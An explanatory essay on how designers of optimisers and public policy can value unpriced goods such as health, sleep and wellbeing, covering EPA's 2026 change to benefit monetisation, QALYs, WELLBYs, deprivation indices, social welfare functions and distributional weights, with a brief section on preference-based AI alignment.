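Good surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried asking language models instead of people. In an early test, James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe found that GPT-3.5 gave realistic estimates of willingness to pay for ordinary products and their features. Training it on earlier surveys improved its answers about new features of a familiar product, but not about new kinds of product or about differences between groups of customers.

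Benjamin Maier and colleagues reported better results in 2025 from 57 surveys about personal-care products. The models' answers clustered too closely together when the researchers asked for a rating directly, so they let the models reply in words and measured how similar each reply was to a set of reference statements. The results reached 90% of the consistency that people show when they answer the same survey twice.

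Predicting individuals is harder. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, which are models given a person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions and used to predict how that person would respond. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modelled averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

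The successful tests mostly concern products that people buy often, which have sales data and are covered extensively in models' training data. Designers would most like to replace surveys about goods with no market, but for those goods there is nothing to check a model's answers against. A model may also repeat the published value of a famous oil spill from its training data. Models can help to draft questions or find confusing wording, but their answers are not evidence of what people who live near a particular river would accept.

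### When the health column is empty

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a money value on the illness and death that air-pollution rules prevent. In January 2026, it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone but continued to estimate what the rules cost industry. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which deals with nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help form both fine particles and ozone, and the document describes their effect on health as an externality.

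The rule tightens some emissions limits but loosens the one for large, efficient turbines that run at no more than 45% of capacity. At a discount rate of 3%, EPA estimates that the tighter limits would cost $19.4 million and the looser one would save $53.2 million to $106.4 million, depending on how many of these turbines companies build. The rule therefore appears to save between $33.8 million and $87 million. By 2032, the tighter limits would cut emissions by 578 tons a year, while the looser one would add 282 to 563 tons. The dollar total excludes these changes in emissions, which EPA reports in a separate table.

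A designer who cannot value a ton precisely can still calculate what value would change the decision. In the higher case, the efficient turbines that companies build in an average year save $20.8 million over their lifetimes, after their extra capital cost, and emit 94 more tons a year. If those emissions continue for 30 years, discounting them at 3% gives about 1,840 tons, and

$20.8 million ÷ 1,840 tons ≈ $11,000 per ton.

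If a ton of nitrogen oxides does more than $11,000 of harm, the looser limit costs society more than it saves. Counting the carbon dioxide that efficient turbines avoid by burning less fuel would raise this threshold somewhat. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell that the decision depends on the dollar value given to a ton's harm.

EPA says it made the change because its estimates were too uncertain. When it could not fully model the atmosphere, it had often multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton. That average does not account for how many people live downwind or how local weather and chemistry turn emissions into particles. EPA adds that effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and that its single figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". It will keep counting the tons avoided, but will not put a money value on them again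 until it is confident enough in its models.

The criticism of the average is fair, since a ton emitted beside a city does more harm than one in a desert, but Resources for the Future objects to the remedy. EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and outside scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed its methods. Those panels found good evidence that fine particles cause deaths even below the legal limit, with no known safe level. Costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still reports them in dollars and discusses their uncertainty in one short section. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, similarly said EPA could have given a range.

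EPA's turbine estimate counts fuel savings over each efficient turbine's full 30-year life, but counts the running costs of the tighter limits only up to 2032. EPA acknowledges leaving out later running costs and says it has probably overestimated the cost for each affected turbine. It could also have given a number for the health benefits, with the same kind of caveat.

The EPA denies that it now ignores health. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact," its spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). The agency also told The Daily Beast that the Biden administration had left many pollutants without a money value (*Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*, 2026). The law professor Richard Revesz argues in KIOS's *The EPA is changing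 how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. An official can still read a description of asthma and give it weight, but an optimiser that just adds up a column of figures can't make that judgement and treats a blank as zero.

The value left out when a good has no price can be very large. In 2024, the EPA estimated that a stricter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032. At the value the EPA had been using, about $11.7 million per statistical life, preventing 4,500 deaths is worth about $53 billion. An analysis that put no money value on those deaths would therefore leave out most of the standard's benefit.

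Estimates for larger rules differ widely. In September 2026, EPA repealed limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, which it said would save $310 billion. KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants* notes that in 2024 the agency had expected the limits to bring $120 billion in health benefits by 2047. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the health benefits lost through the repeal at more than double EPA's estimated savings. These estimates cover different periods, and neither health figure includes the damage from climate change. On health alone, the repeal looks worthwhile using EPA's 2024 figure and harmful using Resources for the Future's. EPA is right that the uncertainty matters, but leaving the benefit blank hides it by treating the benefit as zero.

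### Whether some things should have a price

Some critics would object to the health column even if every estimate in it were accurate. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways. They use a tool, respect a person and love a child, and someone who asks what a friend is worth in money has misunderstood friendship. Willingness to pay is a suitable measure for things that people use and can replace. For a forest or a human life, it measures what someone would spend as a consumer and leaves out the reasons they might give as a citizen in a public debate.

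Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) adds that putting a price on something can change it. One of his examples is an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran at day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the ten centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as a service they could buy. The number of late arrivals stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

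In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue against putting money values on unpriced goods in environmental policy. They say that the idea of a statistical life obscures the deaths of real people, and that a sum of money does not distinguish a risk someone chose from one that a factory imposed on them. Discounting at 3% a year also makes a death 50 years from now count less than a quarter as much as a death today. They also think that benefits that are hard to measure are in practice left out of the calculation, even when analysts carefully mention them in the text.

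Some survey respondents seem to share these objections and refuse to name or accept any price. Researchers usually drop such answers or count them as votes against paying, so the people who object most strongly to the trade may have the least influence on the result.

Defenders of pricing reply that choices imply a price anyway. A road authority that pays €1 million for a barrier expected to save one life, but refuses to pay €3 million for another barrier expected to do the same, has acted as if a life were worth between €1 million and €3 million. If nobody works out these implied values, they can differ widely from one decision to the next, and some people arguably die because decision-makers declined to compare the options. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that moving the same money to the most effective ones could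 save about 60,000 more lives a year.

The reply is weaker against Anderson than against someone who objects only to doing the calculation. An economist can calculate a price from the road authority's decisions afterwards, just as one can calculate the welfare weights of a market, but that does not show that the authority decided by price or should have. It may have refused the second barrier because the money was for a hospital. Sandel's evidence is also less relevant here because it concerns charging people, and using a number in a planning model does not charge anyone. The parcel company's planner can add €13 to the cost of a night trip without offering residents' sleep for sale, although the company may come to see the noise as something it has paid for.

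Designers of optimisers have less freedom than citizens to refuse to price a good. If an objective is a single sum, leaving sleep or health out of it sets their value at zero, which no critic of pricing wants. The alternative is to keep the good out of the sum and forbid the optimiser to let it fall below a set level, for example by closing the district to lorries between midnight and five. That rule also has an implied price, called its shadow price, which is how much the objective falls when the constraint is tightened by one unit. But the optimiser must follow the rule however much money a night trip would save.

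## Measuring health, wellbeing and needs without prices

A designer who does not want to value health or sleep in money still needs a unit to measure them in. The right unit depends on what makes a person's life go well, and philosophers call a view about this an account of welfare. Suppose a town can spend a grant on hip operations, a night bus or clean water for its poorest street. Someone who thinks people are well off when they get what they want may rank these options differently from someone who cares about how satisfied people are, or about whether they are healthy, educated and free to act.

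### Three accounts of welfare

According to the preference account, a person's life goes better the more they get of what they prefer. This lets people judge their own lives, so no official has to decide whether a musician should have taken a safer job. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a difficult case for this account. A traveller meets a sick stranger, hopes she recovers and never hears of her again. If she recovers, the traveller has got what he wanted, but his life seems no better. Supporters can limit the account to preferences about a person's own life, or to those the person would have if fully informed, but then they need to justify leaving out the rest.

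The experience account avoids this problem by judging a life on how it feels or seems to the person living it. It is hard to see how something could be good for a person if it never affected their experience. In 1974 Robert Nozick challenged this account by imagining a machine that could supply any experience a person chose. He thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in it.

Self-reported health can mislead because people adapt to deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. An optimiser that relied on these answers would direct medical care to the widowers. It could also raise its score by teaching people to expect less. Adaptation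 distorts preferences too, because people often stop wanting what they have no chance of getting.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum assess wellbeing by capabilities, which are what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. Accounts based on needs similarly list what anyone must have. Measuring capabilities distinguishes a starving person from one who is fasting, even if both eat the same, because only the person fasting could choose to eat. It also counts people who lack these capabilities as deprived, whatever they tell an interviewer. But someone has to write the list, and a person who has everything on it can still be miserable.

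### Turning health into QALYs

The QALY is based mainly on people's preferences, expressed in years of life instead of money. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state no better than being dead counts as 0. Patients describe their health on the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each answer is scored from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems), so 11111 is full health. A scoring table called a value set then converts the five digits into one number by subtracting an amount for each problem (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026).

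The values given to health states come from interviews with the public. An interviewer might offer someone a choice between ten years with severe pain and a shorter life in full health, and vary the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the painful state has a value of 7/10 = 0.7. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes a second version for states that seem worse than being dead. The person chooses between x years in full health and a life of ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state. If they are indifferent at x = 5, then 10 + 10v = 5, and the state's value v is −0.5.

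*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 UK adults in 2023, each of whom valued ten health states. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and a statistical model estimated the values of the rest. The worst state has a value of −0.567, so a treatment that only prolonged life in that state would lose QALYs.

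For example, a patient with the profile 21341 has slight trouble walking, moderate trouble with usual activities and severe pain. If the value set subtracts 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35 from 1 for these problems, the patient's health is valued at 0.50. Treatment A raises this to 0.80 for ten years without prolonging life, a gain of 10 × 0.30 = 3 QALYs. Treatment B leaves it at 0.50 but adds five years of life, a gain of 5 × 0.50 = 2.5 QALYs. Each treatment costs £75,000. The table, which ignores discounting, shows what happens if a new value set raises 0.50 to 0.65 and 0.80 to 0.85.

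| Treatment | QALYs, old values | Cost per QALY | QALYs, new values | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less pain for ten years | 3.0 | £25,000 | 2.0 | £37,500 |
| B: five more years of life | 2.5 | £30,000 | 3.25 | £23,100 |

Changing the values assigned to health states can change which treatment is the better buy, even if the treatments stay the same. The UK recently changed its values. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) applied the new ones to 39 past decisions by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Average gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) rose by 12.5% for cancer treatments and fell by 37.5% for non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without prolonging it.

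NICE argues that the old values, based on interviews from the early 1990s, probably no longer reflect what the public cares about. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's trade association, that NICE confirmed the switch to new values on 27 August 2026. But the new interviews ask people about their own health, not about how a health service should set priorities. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that when researchers ask people how to prioritise care at the end of life, many put quality of life ahead of living longer, whereas the new values tend to favour living longer.

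NICE now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY to decide whether a medicine is worth its cost, and £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases. The standard range was previously £20,000 to £30,000, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the rise was the first formal increase since 1999. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) explains that ministers have also taken a limited power to set the threshold themselves.

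A higher threshold admits more medicines, but the money for them has to come from other care. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If that is still roughly right, spending £35,000 on a medicine that yields one QALY means giving up nearly three QALYs elsewhere.

The QALY also raises a problem about disability. If a disabled person's health has a value of 0.65, saving their life for ten years counts as 6.5 QALYs, against 10 for someone in full health, so an optimiser with one ventilator would give it to the person in full health. People who live with a disability often rate their health higher than the public does. This may be the kind of adaptation that worried Sen, or they may know more about what life with the disability is like. A designer cannot tell which explanation is right from the scores alone,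 and the answer affects whose ratings to use.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

The WELLBY comes closest to the experience account. It counts points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, although a person's overall verdict on their life is not the same as how their days feel. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging spending proposals, explains that analysts ask people how satisfied they are, then use statistics to estimate the effect of circumstances such as a new park or a lost job, rather than asking people to judge those effects themselves. Unemployed people, for example, are less satisfied than their lower incomes alone would explain.

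In its 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, HM Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of two estimates. The lower estimate starts from the value of about £70,000 that government analysts then gave a QALY. They took the gap between full health and a state no better than death to be about seven points of life satisfaction, which makes one point worth £10,000.

The higher estimate comes from the effect of income. Research on lottery winners suggested that satisfaction rises by about 1.25 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. With an income of around £29,000, the most a person could pay for one more point and be no less satisfied overall is

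£29,000 × (1 − e^(−1/1.25)) ≈ £16,000.

This is the same formula that gave the patients' bids for the last dose of medicine. The compensation for losing a point of satisfaction would be £29,000 × (e^(1/1.25) − 1), or about £35,500, so the official value also depends on whether people are buying satisfaction or giving it up. The Treasury avoids one fault of bidding by using a single value for everyone, so a poor person's point counts as much as a rich person's. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update the guidance, and she referred to the 2021 text and the new *Green Book* (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

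WELLBYs work poorly for small effects. Based on house prices, the parcel company's night lorries cost residents €96,000 a year. At about €15,000 per WELLBY, that is 6.4 WELLBYs, or 0.007 points of life satisfaction per resident if 900 people live in the district. Researchers would need to survey roughly a million people on noisy streets and another million on quiet ones to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

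One person's 7 may also not mean the same as another's. If each person uses the scale consistently, many of these differences cancel out when analysts look at changes over time. It is a bigger problem if some steps on the scale represent more welfare than others. Suppose a policy raises one person from 5 to 7 and lowers another from 9 to 8. The total rises by one point, but if the step between 8 and 9 represents three times as much welfare as each step in the middle, the policy does more harm than good. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that stretching the scale in this way can reverse many published comparisons of average happiness.

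In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found, using data on about 700,000 people in three countries, that satisfaction scores predicted whether people would later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. This suggests that the steps between scores are not wildly uneven, though it does not prove that they are the same size for everyone.

### Counting deprivations

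Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a poverty measure that needs neither prices nor satisfaction scores. An analyst chooses a list of essentials, gives each a weight and a minimum standard, and adds up the weights of those a person lacks. Anyone whose total reaches a cutoff counts as poor. The index is H × A, where H is the share of people who are poor and A is the average total among the poor.

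The table applies the method to four households of equal size, with a cutoff of one third.

| Household | Nutrition (1/3) | Schooling (1/3) | Clean water (1/6) | Electricity (1/6) | Total | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks | has | lacks | has | 1/2 | yes |
| 2 | has | lacks | lacks | lacks | 2/3 | yes |
| 3 | has | has | has | lacks | 1/6 | no |
| 4 | has | has | has | has | 0 | no |

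Half the households are poor, and the average total among them is 7/12, so the index is 0.5 × 7/12 = 0.29. If someone connects household 2 to the electricity grid, the index falls to 0.25. A simple headcount would not show this improvement, because just as many households are poor as before.

Connecting household 3 leaves the index at 0.29, because that household was already below the cutoff. An optimiser that minimised the index could even take electricity from household 4 to supply household 2, since household 4 would still not count as poor. The minimum standards have a similar effect within each column, where a household that lacks nutrition counts the same whether its members are slightly underfed or starving.

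The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses the same method, with ten indicators of health, education and living standards and a cutoff of one third. In October 2025, the United Nations Development Programme and Alkire's research group at Oxford counted 1.1 billion poor people in 109 countries, or about 18% of their population. The economist Martin Ravallion has objected that such indices hide trade-offs in their weights. In the example, lacking both water and electricity counts as much as lacking food, which few people would accept if asked. A designer has to choose some weights, but can publish them and invite people to dispute them.

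### Official measures beyond GDP

In 2024, UN member states asked for a small set of indicators that every country could use to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed an expert group in May 2025, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. The group was to present its work during the General Assembly session that ended in September 2026, and negotiations between governments would follow. A set of indicators can show a minister that incomes have risen while health has worsened, but an optimiser's objective must also specify how much worse health is acceptable for a given rise in income.

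The UK government tells officials to express a project's benefits in pounds where they can and to describe the rest. Officials may not reject a project just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some fixed level. A project whose priced benefits are smaller than its costs can therefore still go ahead if its unpriced benefits are large. This works because a person makes the final decision and can weigh the benefits that were only described. An optimiser that counts missing values as zero would leave them out.

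### Preferences as the target for AI

Many AI systems use people's choices to infer their preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Designers often assume that people choose option c with a probability proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's utility and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If β is 1 and a user opens a video feed instead of messaging a friend 73% of the time, the system infers that the feed is worth one more unit of utility to them.

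*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's mistakes are systematic, not just random noise around their true preferences. It cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd theory that people act to frustrate their own preferences. A single utility score also assumes that people can compare everything they value. Someone torn between a career and a friendship may have no rate at which they would trade one for the other, but a system that learns such a score will infer one anyway.

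Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use learned rewards only for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For broader uses, they would have each AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects, rather than try to maximise everyone's combined preferences. A hospital's scheduling system, for example, would follow rules that patients and staff had agreed on, and a general assistant would try to meet the standards of a good assistant.

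*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to the institutions that deploy AI. A platform measures a user's wish for connection as "daily active users", its investors measure it as quarterly revenue, and each step loses information about what the user wanted. Users' choices cannot restore that information, because they look the same whether they come from conviction, social pressure or addiction. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction, but to identify those choices they need some idea of what is good for people.

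Edelman and colleagues also doubt that written principles are enough, because a plain-language list has no structure that separates a lasting value from a slogan. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment, not the longest possible life.

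Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent support for each other. Their criticism of inferred preferences is persuasive, and the TikTok users who wanted everyone to leave the app together are a real example of people whose choices mislead about what they want. The alternatives are less developed, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Both proposals, like capability lists, also raise the question of who decides what counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should agree on it, but agreement is hardest to reach where values conflict most. For now, designers can more easily use these proposals to decide what a system should refuse to do or ask about than to get a number for it to maximise.

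### Choosing a unit

| Decision | Suitable unit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Which treatments to fund from a health budget | QALY | benefits outside health; full credit for prolonging a disabled person's life |
| Whether to fund job support or services for lonely people | WELLBY | deprivation that people have got used to; small effects |
| Where to provide water, food or schools first | deprivation count | hardship below the cutoff; how severe each lack is; how people feel |
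| How to trade off ordinary goods that people buy | willingness to pay | the needs of people with little money |
| How an AI assistant should treat its users | agreed standards for the role | how to rank actions that all meet the standards |

If a decision affects several kinds of welfare, a designer can rank the options in more than one unit. The town with the grant may find that clean water comes first on a deprivation count and hip operations come first in WELLBYs, perhaps because people on the poorest street have stopped expecting anything better. The town would then have to decide whether people's low expectations should give their needs lower priority, which more precise surveys could not settle.

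Adding QALYs and WELLBYs together is riskier than comparing them, because they overlap. A hip operation that relieves pain gains QALYs, and it also gains WELLBYs by making the patient more satisfied with life, so an objective that includes both counts the same relief twice. To avoid this, the designer could use QALYs for the patient and WELLBYs only for other people, such as a daughter who no longer has to spend her evenings caring for the patient.

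## Deciding how much each person's gain should count

Most plans help some people and harm others, so besides measuring what each person gains or loses, an optimiser needs a social welfare function to combine everyone's welfare into one score. The function determines whether a large gain for one person can make up for a smaller loss to another, and whether it matters which of them was worse off to begin with.

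### Three ways of adding up welfare

The utilitarian form adds up everyone's welfare. The prioritarian form gives extra weight to people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of their welfare. Raising someone from 4 to 9 then counts as much as raising someone from 64 to 81. The maximin form, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person's welfare. The table applies all three to a choice between plans that affect two people, Ann and Ben.

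| Plan | Ann | Ben | Utilitarian (sum) | Prioritarian (sum of square roots) | Maximin (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 4 | **104** | 12 | 4 |
| Y | 64 | 25 | 89 | **13** | 25 |
| Z | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 | **36** |

Each form ranks a different plan first. A utilitarian would move from Y to X because Ann gains 36 points and Ben loses 21, even though Ben already has less. Maximin would justify any loss to Ann for the smallest gain to Ben, as long as she did not end up below him.

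The prioritarian form avoids both extremes but needs more information. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which functions are possible under different assumptions about comparing people's welfare. If nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, no function meets a short list of reasonable conditions, as Kenneth Arrow proved. If people can compare gains but not levels, only the sum is possible. If they can compare levels but not gains, the function has to rank outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off or the best-off person. Square roots also require a true zero. Adding 100 to every number in the table leaves the utilitarian and maximin choices unchanged, but switches the prioritarian choice from Y to X. A designer who applies square roots to a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 is therefore assuming that the scale's 0 is a true zero.

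Optimising any unweighted average, including a model's accuracy, amounts to a judgement about how to distribute value, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out, so designers who refuse to choose a function still make that judgement. Suppose a diagnostic model serves 95 patients from one group and 5 from another. Its average accuracy improves if accuracy rises by one percentage point for the larger group and falls by 18 points for the smaller.

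Developers face the same choice when they train a model on feedback from groups that disagree. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning each group's preferences from the moral choice of how to combine them. Besides the sum and the worst-off group's value, it considers Nash welfare, which is based on multiplying the values together. Plan Y also scores highest on Nash welfare, since 64 × 25 is more than 100 × 4 or 36 × 36.

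### What a bad welfare function does

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish an AI system that serves its operator's goals from one that takes account of everyone it affects. They use social welfare functions as an ideal benchmark for the second. If each extra unit of consumption adds the same utility, whoever receives it, maximising the utilitarian sum means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it. A designer who tells an optimiser to maximise total income has adopted this welfare function, perhaps without thinking about welfare.

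Korinek and Balwit warn that a bad social welfare function "will create social harm" even when the people who impose it mean well. Most social welfare functions score only outcomes, and may leave out duties that people consider binding. An operator who wants to help everyone can still misjudge what society wants, or fail to notice that its wishes have changed, and would then in effect be a dictator.

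They also accept Arrow's conclusion that there is no general way to combine people's rankings into one consistent ranking for society. They would therefore have AI systems follow only rankings that people broadly agree on, and leave the rest to politics, law and individual freedom. All three forms in the table would prefer plan Y to one that left Ann with 60 and Ben with 20, so an optimiser could safely reject that plan, but it would have no such agreement to guide its choice among X, Y and Z. This limit is sensible for decisions that can wait, but it doesn't help when a choice must be made now, such as which patient should get a hospital's only dose of a medicine.

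### From a welfare function to a weight

Many optimisers add up money, and a designer can adjust the sum by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight. Suppose a person with income y has utility y^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln y if η = 1. One more euro then adds y^−η to their utility. The number η (eta) describes how quickly a euro loses value as income rises. At η = 1, it is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Dividing by the value of a euro to someone with the average income gives

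weight = (average income / own income)^η.

| Own income | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of average | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Half of average | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ten times the average | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The two patients who needed the last dose of medicine had incomes of 1,000 and 100,000, and would have paid at most 865 and 4,877. The poorer patient's weight is 100^η times the richer one's, and the richer patient's bid is 5.64 times as high. The medicine therefore goes to the poorer patient if

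η > ln 5.64 / ln 100 ≈ 0.38.

The hospital does not need to settle on an exact value, because everyone who thinks η is above 0.38 would make the same choice.

Weights are accurate only for small changes. The patients in the example have logarithmic utility, so η = 1 is correct for them, and their needs differ by a factor of 40. Yet at η = 1 the poorer patient's weighted bid is only about 18 times the richer one's. The weight values every euro at the patient's current income, but a patient who gives up 865 of 1,000 euros finds each further euro harder to spare. When a decision puts a large part of someone's income at stake, the designer should calculate that person's utility before and after instead of using a weight.

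The designer also has to weight the cost of a detour by the income of whoever pays it. Night lorries do about €13 of harm per trip to the residents of one district. If those residents have half the average income and η is 1.3, the weighted harm is about €32, and a €25 detour becomes worth taking. But this assumes that the people who pay for the detour have average incomes. If the parcel company passes the €25 on to customers as poor as the residents, the harm and the cost get the same weight and the detour is again too expensive.

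Two judgements can go into η. One is how much less an extra euro adds to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, which researchers can try to measure. The other is whether to give priority to people who are worse off even when the gain in welfare is the same, which is a moral question.

### Weights in official guidance

The 2022 edition of the UK's *Green Book* set η at 1.3, close to the 1.26 that Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated in 2008 from surveys of income and life satisfaction. The *Green Book* figure therefore reflects how much less extra income adds to wellbeing as people get richer, but gives no extra priority to the worse off. The logarithmic curve behind the Treasury's value for a WELLBY implies an η of 1.

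In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, in November 2023. The new version allowed agencies to use weights, with a suggested η of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe who gains and who loses without weighting those gains and losses.

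Some official values already contain a weight. Richer people will usually pay more to reduce a risk of death, so an agency that uses one value of a statistical life for everyone has raised the value for the poor and lowered it for the rich, relative to what each would pay. Multiplying that common value by a distributional weight would adjust for income twice. With η = 1.3, one death among people with a tenth of the average income would count as much as 20 deaths among people with the average income, which few supporters of weights would want.

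### Leaving redistribution to taxes

In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known argument against using weights, which is that legal rules should be efficient and redistribution should happen through taxes and benefits. The argument also applies to public projects. Suppose a city can build a clinic on one of two sites. The first is worth €10 million to rich residents and nothing to poor ones, and the second is worth €6 million to poor residents and nothing to rich ones. Weights would favour the second site. But the city could build on the first, tax the rich an extra €8 million and give the money to the poor. The rich would then gain €2 million and the poor €8 million, so both groups would do better than with the second site.

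Taxes discourage work, but Kaplow and Shavell argue that favouring the poor in other ways has the same effect. If people with low incomes get priority for clinics, medicine and quiet streets, anyone who earns more loses some of that priority, much as they would lose money to a tax. Choosing the second site would therefore discourage work too, and would also waste the €4 million difference between the sites.

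The waste can be much greater than that. At η = 1.3, an optimiser would take up to €20 from people on the average income to provide €1 of benefit to someone on a tenth of it. Sending that person cash would be far cheaper. In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020), Nathaniel Hendren estimated how much it costs the US government to move a dollar to people at each income level, allowing for the effect of taxes on what people earn. He concluded that a dollar of benefit to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. Efficiency alone therefore justifies some weighting, but much less than the official values of η imply.

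All of this depends on the transfer taking place. If the city builds the clinic for the rich and the council then votes down the tax, the poor get nothing. Weitzman thought such compensation was hardly ever paid, and evidence from trade supports him. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that workers' earnings fell in the parts of the United States most exposed to Chinese imports, and that extra government payments offset only a small part of the loss.

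Taxes are also a poor way to respond to need. A tax office sees what people earn, but two people with the same income may differ greatly in how badly they need a medicine.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument is therefore strongest for a government that controls both the project and the tax system. The designer of a hospital's software controls neither taxes nor benefits, and has good reason to use weights unless someone has committed to making the transfers. If the organisation can send people cash, the cost of sending it sets a sensible upper limit on the weights, because an optimiser should not spend €20 to deliver a benefit that the organisation could provide directly for €2.

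### Inferring weights from past policy

A designer who does not want to choose weights could copy those implied by an existing policy. A government may put one household ahead of another either because that household gains more or because the government cares more about its gains, and a list of recipients does not show which. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate the two. They first estimate how much each household gains from a programme. They then look for the welfare weights, and the values placed on different outcomes, that best explain the order in which the programme ranked households. In their model, a household's priority is

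weight × (value of its gains in consumption, health and schooling + a fixed value for being included) + error.

They apply this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of about $20 a month. Its administrators randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to receive it first, so researchers could measure its effects by comparing those villages with the rest. It raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced illness among young children, but on average hardly changed school attendance.

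The programme's ranking strongly favoured indigenous households, with a coefficient of 0.61 on a logarithmic scale. But these households also gained more, and after accounting for this, Björkegren and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.04). The programme therefore appears to have given slightly less weight to the same gain when it went to an indigenous household. The implied weights were higher for larger families and for those whose head had less education, and fell by about 12% with each doubling of income. The 12% figure understates how much the programme favoured the poor, because the method measures consumption in logarithms, which already makes a peso count for more in a poor household.

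The method can also show what different values would lead to. If the only goal had been school attendance, the programme would have given priority to richer households, and missed school days would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 per child each month. With equal weights for all households, it would have favoured indigenous families even more than it did.

In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues also asked 429 Mexican residents whom such a programme should favour. They describe the answers as similar to the programme's implied weights, but the match is loose. Residents gave slightly more weight to indigenous households than the programme did, and more to children's health. Their weight on low income was less than half as strong as the programme's, and its confidence interval included zero.

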